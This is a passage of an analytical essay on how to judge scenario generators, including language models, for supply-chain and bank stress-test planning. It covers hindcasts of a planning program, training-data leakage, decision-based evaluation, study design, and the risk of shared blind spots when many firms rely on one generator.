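Managers can guard against this by calculating how likely a disruption must be to justify every change that a scenario prompts. Each extra week of stock costs 0.1 million and saves 2 million in a year when the disruption outlasts the rest of the stock, so it breaks even if the annual chance of such a disruption is 5 percent. To justify the extra 14 weeks, managers must therefore believe there is at least a 5 percent annual chance of a disruption lasting about half a year. Those who could believe 5 percent for a 14-week disruption may find it absurd for a 30-week one.

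Bank supervisors have a related problem, because a single year's scenario can change how much capital a bank must hold. Campbell reports that the US Federal Reserve's September reforms include averaging stress-test results over two years. Averaging limits the damage from one badly chosen scenario, but it slows the response to a real new danger. A manufacturer that averaged last year's answer of 6 weeks with this year's 12 would hold 9 weeks' worth, and in a 14-week disruption it would lose 10.9 million instead of 5.2 million.

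### Polyscene's test on past events

In a hindcast, people generate scenarios as of a past date and compare them with what then happened, so they don't have to wait several years for results. Polyscene, a planning program built by Abdelwahed and colleagues, is a helpful comparison because it isn't a language model and wasn't trained on any news about the years it covers.

Each run started from a "board", a description of the situation on 1 January 2021 drawn from sources available by 31 December 2020. Abdelwahed and colleagues then checked what had happened by 1 January 2026. They made four boards for shipping. Each board produced three outcomes, and each outcome was a closed route, diverted ships, or both.

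| Route | What happened by January 2026 | How the matching scenario differed |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | A ship blocked the canal in March 2021, and container lines avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 | For the Red Sea diversion, the cause was a blockage and not attacks on ships |
| Panama Canal | Drought cut traffic from 2023, and Maersk moved one service's cargo by rail | The cause was a blockage, and the ships sailed around South America |
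| Port of Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, closing the port | It added a surge in demand, an inflated order and a surcharge that no source records |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | – |

Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the 2021 blockage as a success, because they had used it to set the traffic level at which the program treats a route as closed. That leaves 11 outcomes, of which three occurred.

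The other eight may not be mistakes. The Hormuz scenarios count as misses, but heavy restrictions on the strait began on 2 March 2026, two months after the test period ended. A refinery's preparations for them would have looked wise by March, even if they had seemed wasteful in January. A scenario can also match the outcome and still mislead. Managers who had read that a blockage would divert ships from Suez would have watched for accidents in the canal, when the useful warning sign was attacks in the Red Sea.

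The program could predict that ships would be diverted, but it also missed the outcome that would have cost a manufacturer most, a production stop. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because diverted ships had delayed parts and materials. The program could not generate a stop because it was limited to five events and a stop needed six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could produce the stops, but their runs with six and seven events gave the same number of outcomes for Suez as those with five.

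### How much hindsight helped

The results for wars look better. The program's scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, and three of those five pairs fought by 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The two false alarms were Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But seven pairs were already tense or hostile on the starting board, and all three wars broke out among those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would include all three 29 percent of the time. Much of the success therefore came from the description of the world in January 2021 rather than from the program's search through possible events.

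Abdelwahed and colleagues limited their hindsight by basing the program's diplomatic and military events on an existing list, setting the thresholds for hostility using news from 2020, and drawing the shipping events from literature published before 2021. But they chose the countries and routes in 2026, when they knew what had happened. An analyst in January 2021 would have had a good reason to study the Suez Canal, but hardly any reason to pick Baltimore out of all the world's ports. They also counted any exchange of strikes between two countries as a war, a looser standard than the one on the starting board, which required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week. They do present the comparison as an illustration of the scenario sets and not as a separate test.

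Choosing the cases by a fixed rule would remove some of this hindsight. For example, researchers could run the program on the 20 busiest ports as of the starting date and report every result, including those for ports where nothing happened.

### When the model has read the answers

A language model is another source of hindsight, because its training text may describe the events it is supposed to anticipate. Researchers call this training-data leakage. If the managers ask a current model for supply disruptions "as of January 2021", it may well write about a huge container ship stuck in the Suez Canal, which happened that March. Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove them from its training.

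Leakage can also be hard to spot. The model might not mention the canal but still write about shipping more often because its training data covers the bad years for shipping that followed. Removing names and dates from the prompt helps only partly. In the forecasting study that included past hyperinflations, models could usually identify the crisis when researchers asked.

Using a model trained only on text from before the chosen date would largely solve the problem, and a few such models exist. But they are usually weaker than current models, so testing them reveals little about the generator the managers would actually use. Retrieved documents can also introduce information from after the chosen date. A web page from 2020 may include later edits, and a search engine may rank an obscure article about canal accidents highly because of what happened in 2021.

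Another approach is to compare results for events before and after the model's training text ends. Suppose a generator's scenarios include eight of ten disruptions from the earlier period but only three of ten from the later period. The drop suggests leakage, although the later events may just have been harder to foresee. The later result is the fairer measure, but with only ten events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

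The cleanest test is to generate scenarios now, save them with a date, and open them in a year or two. This test is slow, but the managers could start it this week at almost no cost.

### Good decisions that look bad

Even a hindcast without leakage measures only whether the scenarios included events that later happened. Generating more scenarios can raise this score, since a set of 10,000 would include almost any event. The managers would then have to pick out the important scenarios, which they could not have done before the events happened.

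Hindcasting the decision makes more sense. The managers choose one stock level without the scenarios and another with them, then calculate what each would have cost in the years that followed. Suppose those years brought disruptions of 1, 0, 3, 9 and 0 weeks. Holding 6 weeks of stock would have cost 9 million in total, and holding 12 weeks would have cost 6 million. But this result depends on one event. If the nine-week disruption had lasted only six weeks, 6 weeks of stock would have cost 3 million and 12 weeks would still have cost 6 million.

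A short test will also often make a good decision look bad. If the true chance of a 14-week disruption is 8 percent a year, 12 weeks of stock is the right choice. Yet the chance that five years pass without one is 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent, and the managers would then conclude that the scenario had wasted their money. Only results from many kinds of decision, at many companies that don't all depend on the same straits, could show whether a generator helps on average.

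### Evidence about people's decisions

Scenario exercises are supposed to counter tunnel vision (considering only familiar futures) and anchoring (staying close to the first assumption). Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of earlier reviews, describe the evidence for this as mixed. Generated scenarios might even make anchoring worse. Managers who have just read eight stories about disruptions of 10 to 16 weeks may treat 10 weeks as normal, even though they wrote that range into the prompt themselves.

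There is some evidence that language models can help people forecast. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which people's forecasts became 23 percent more accurate when they used language models as assistants, without becoming more alike. It adds that other studies support more modest expectations. The models in that research are now old, so the effect could be larger today.

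But a better forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose an assistant moves a manager's estimate of the probability of the long disruption from 8 to 10 percent, which is closer to the truth. The manager will hold 12 weeks of stock at either estimate. Forecast accuracy also doesn't show whether a generated scenario has served its main purpose, which is to raise a question nobody has asked, because forecasters answer questions that somebody else has chosen.

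Research on the scenarios themselves does not establish whether they improve decisions. The G7 experiment, for example, measured simulated portfolio losses and had no outside check, so it cannot show whether a risk committee would invest more wisely after reading the scenarios.

A controlled study would need to compare decisions. Researchers could give teams of managers a simulated company like the manufacturer and randomly assign each team to discuss the plan without scenarios, with scenarios written by people, or with scenarios written by a model. All three groups would need the same amount of time, because careful discussion may help regardless of what the managers read.

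The simulated companies should also differ in their risk of a long disruption. If every company had a 10 percent chance of one, any scenario that frightened the team into buying more stock would look helpful. If half the companies had a 1 percent chance instead, the test would also reveal overspending, because 6 weeks of stock is the better choice for them. The researchers would know the true probabilities, so they could score each decision by its expected loss, which doesn't depend on luck.

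Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40 percent of teams choose the best stock level without scenarios and 60 percent do so with them. Researchers would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A single company can't run a study that size, but it could ask two teams to review the same plan separately and compare the safeguards they propose.

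### False reassurance from a passed test

Managers may also read eight scenarios, find that the plan survives them all, and relax. How much they should relax depends on how often the test would have exposed a weakness if there were one. Suppose they begin with a 30 percent chance that the plan has a serious flaw. If the scenarios would expose such a flaw 60 percent of the time, passing lowers that chance to

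(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 percent.

If the scenarios would expose a flaw only 20 percent of the time, passing them lowers the chance that the plan has a flaw only to 26 percent. A manager who then cuts the stock because the plan passed is taking on more risk based on very little information.

The managers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws. Someone outside the team makes ten copies of the plan and builds one flaw into each, such as a warehouse beside the port or a second supplier that buys its steel from the first. The managers then count how many of the ten flaws the generator exposes. The estimate will probably be too high, because a person had to think of every planted flaw.

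A plan can also pass because the loss calculation is wrong. In the ECB's exercise, some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the required fall in capital. ECB Banking Supervision notes that if a bank needs an implausibly severe scenario, it may have little risk, or its models may not respond enough to the scenario. The manufacturer's original formula had the second problem because it could not count the stock spoiled by the hidden defect.

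Optimism about the response has the same effect. ECB Banking Supervision warned banks about unrealistic plans for limiting the damage, and found some too hopeful about expanding their business during a crisis. It also barred them from assuming government support that had not already been approved. The managers could apply a similar rule by rerunning each scenario without air freight or emergency purchases and checking whether the plan still passes.

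Circumstances also change after a test. *Position* argues that testing an AI system only once, before release, gives developers a false sense of security because new threats keep appearing, and it recommends controlled tests throughout the system's use. It relies on argument rather than an experiment, but the point also applies to a stock plan. A test from last spring is of little use for this winter if the supplier has since moved its factory.

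### When everyone uses the same generator

A blind spot does more damage when many organisations share it. Suppose 20 companies buy the same part, and each company's scenario exercise has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain kind of failure. If the exercises are independent, four companies will miss it on average, and the chance that all 20 miss it is practically zero. If they all rely on one generator's output, the average is still four, but the chance that all 20 miss it is 20 percent.

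The second situation is worse for everyone because twenty unprepared companies would be looking for the same parts on the same day, whereas four could borrow parts from the other 16 or buy from a supplier with some to spare. Choosing models from different developers only partly reduces the problem, because different models often give the same common answers. Using different internal documents and keeping some scenarios written by people would probably help more.

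People can converge on the same ideas without a language model. According to ECB Banking Supervision, economic sanctions and cyberattacks were among the most common triggers in the banks' scenarios, and about a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This overlap may be reasonable, since many banks face the same dangers. The banks' wider narratives varied a good deal, and ECB Banking Supervision says each provided specific insights into how a crisis could spread.

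Safeguards can fail when many organizations share them, even if the scenarios are good. ECB Banking Supervision found that many banks planned similar actions for a crisis, and these may work less well if the banks all act at once. If a popular scenario generator advised every buyer to reserve parts from the same backup supplier, that supplier might promise more than it could deliver. If hundreds of buyers read about a shortage in the generator's scenarios and doubled their orders, they could even cause one. Pérez-Ortiz describes a similar danger with forecasts, which can become self-fulfilling when decision-makers act on them.

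Supervisors have to choose between comparable results and varied scenarios. The Federal Reserve ran all 32 banks through one scenario this year, which makes their results comparable but leaves every bank untested against whatever the scenario omits. Outside review is a partial remedy. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two new provisions in the final framework came from public comments. Through their trade association, the 20 companies could similarly exchange lists of the failures they had considered, while keeping their plans private. A failure that appears on only one list would be a good one for all of them to test next.
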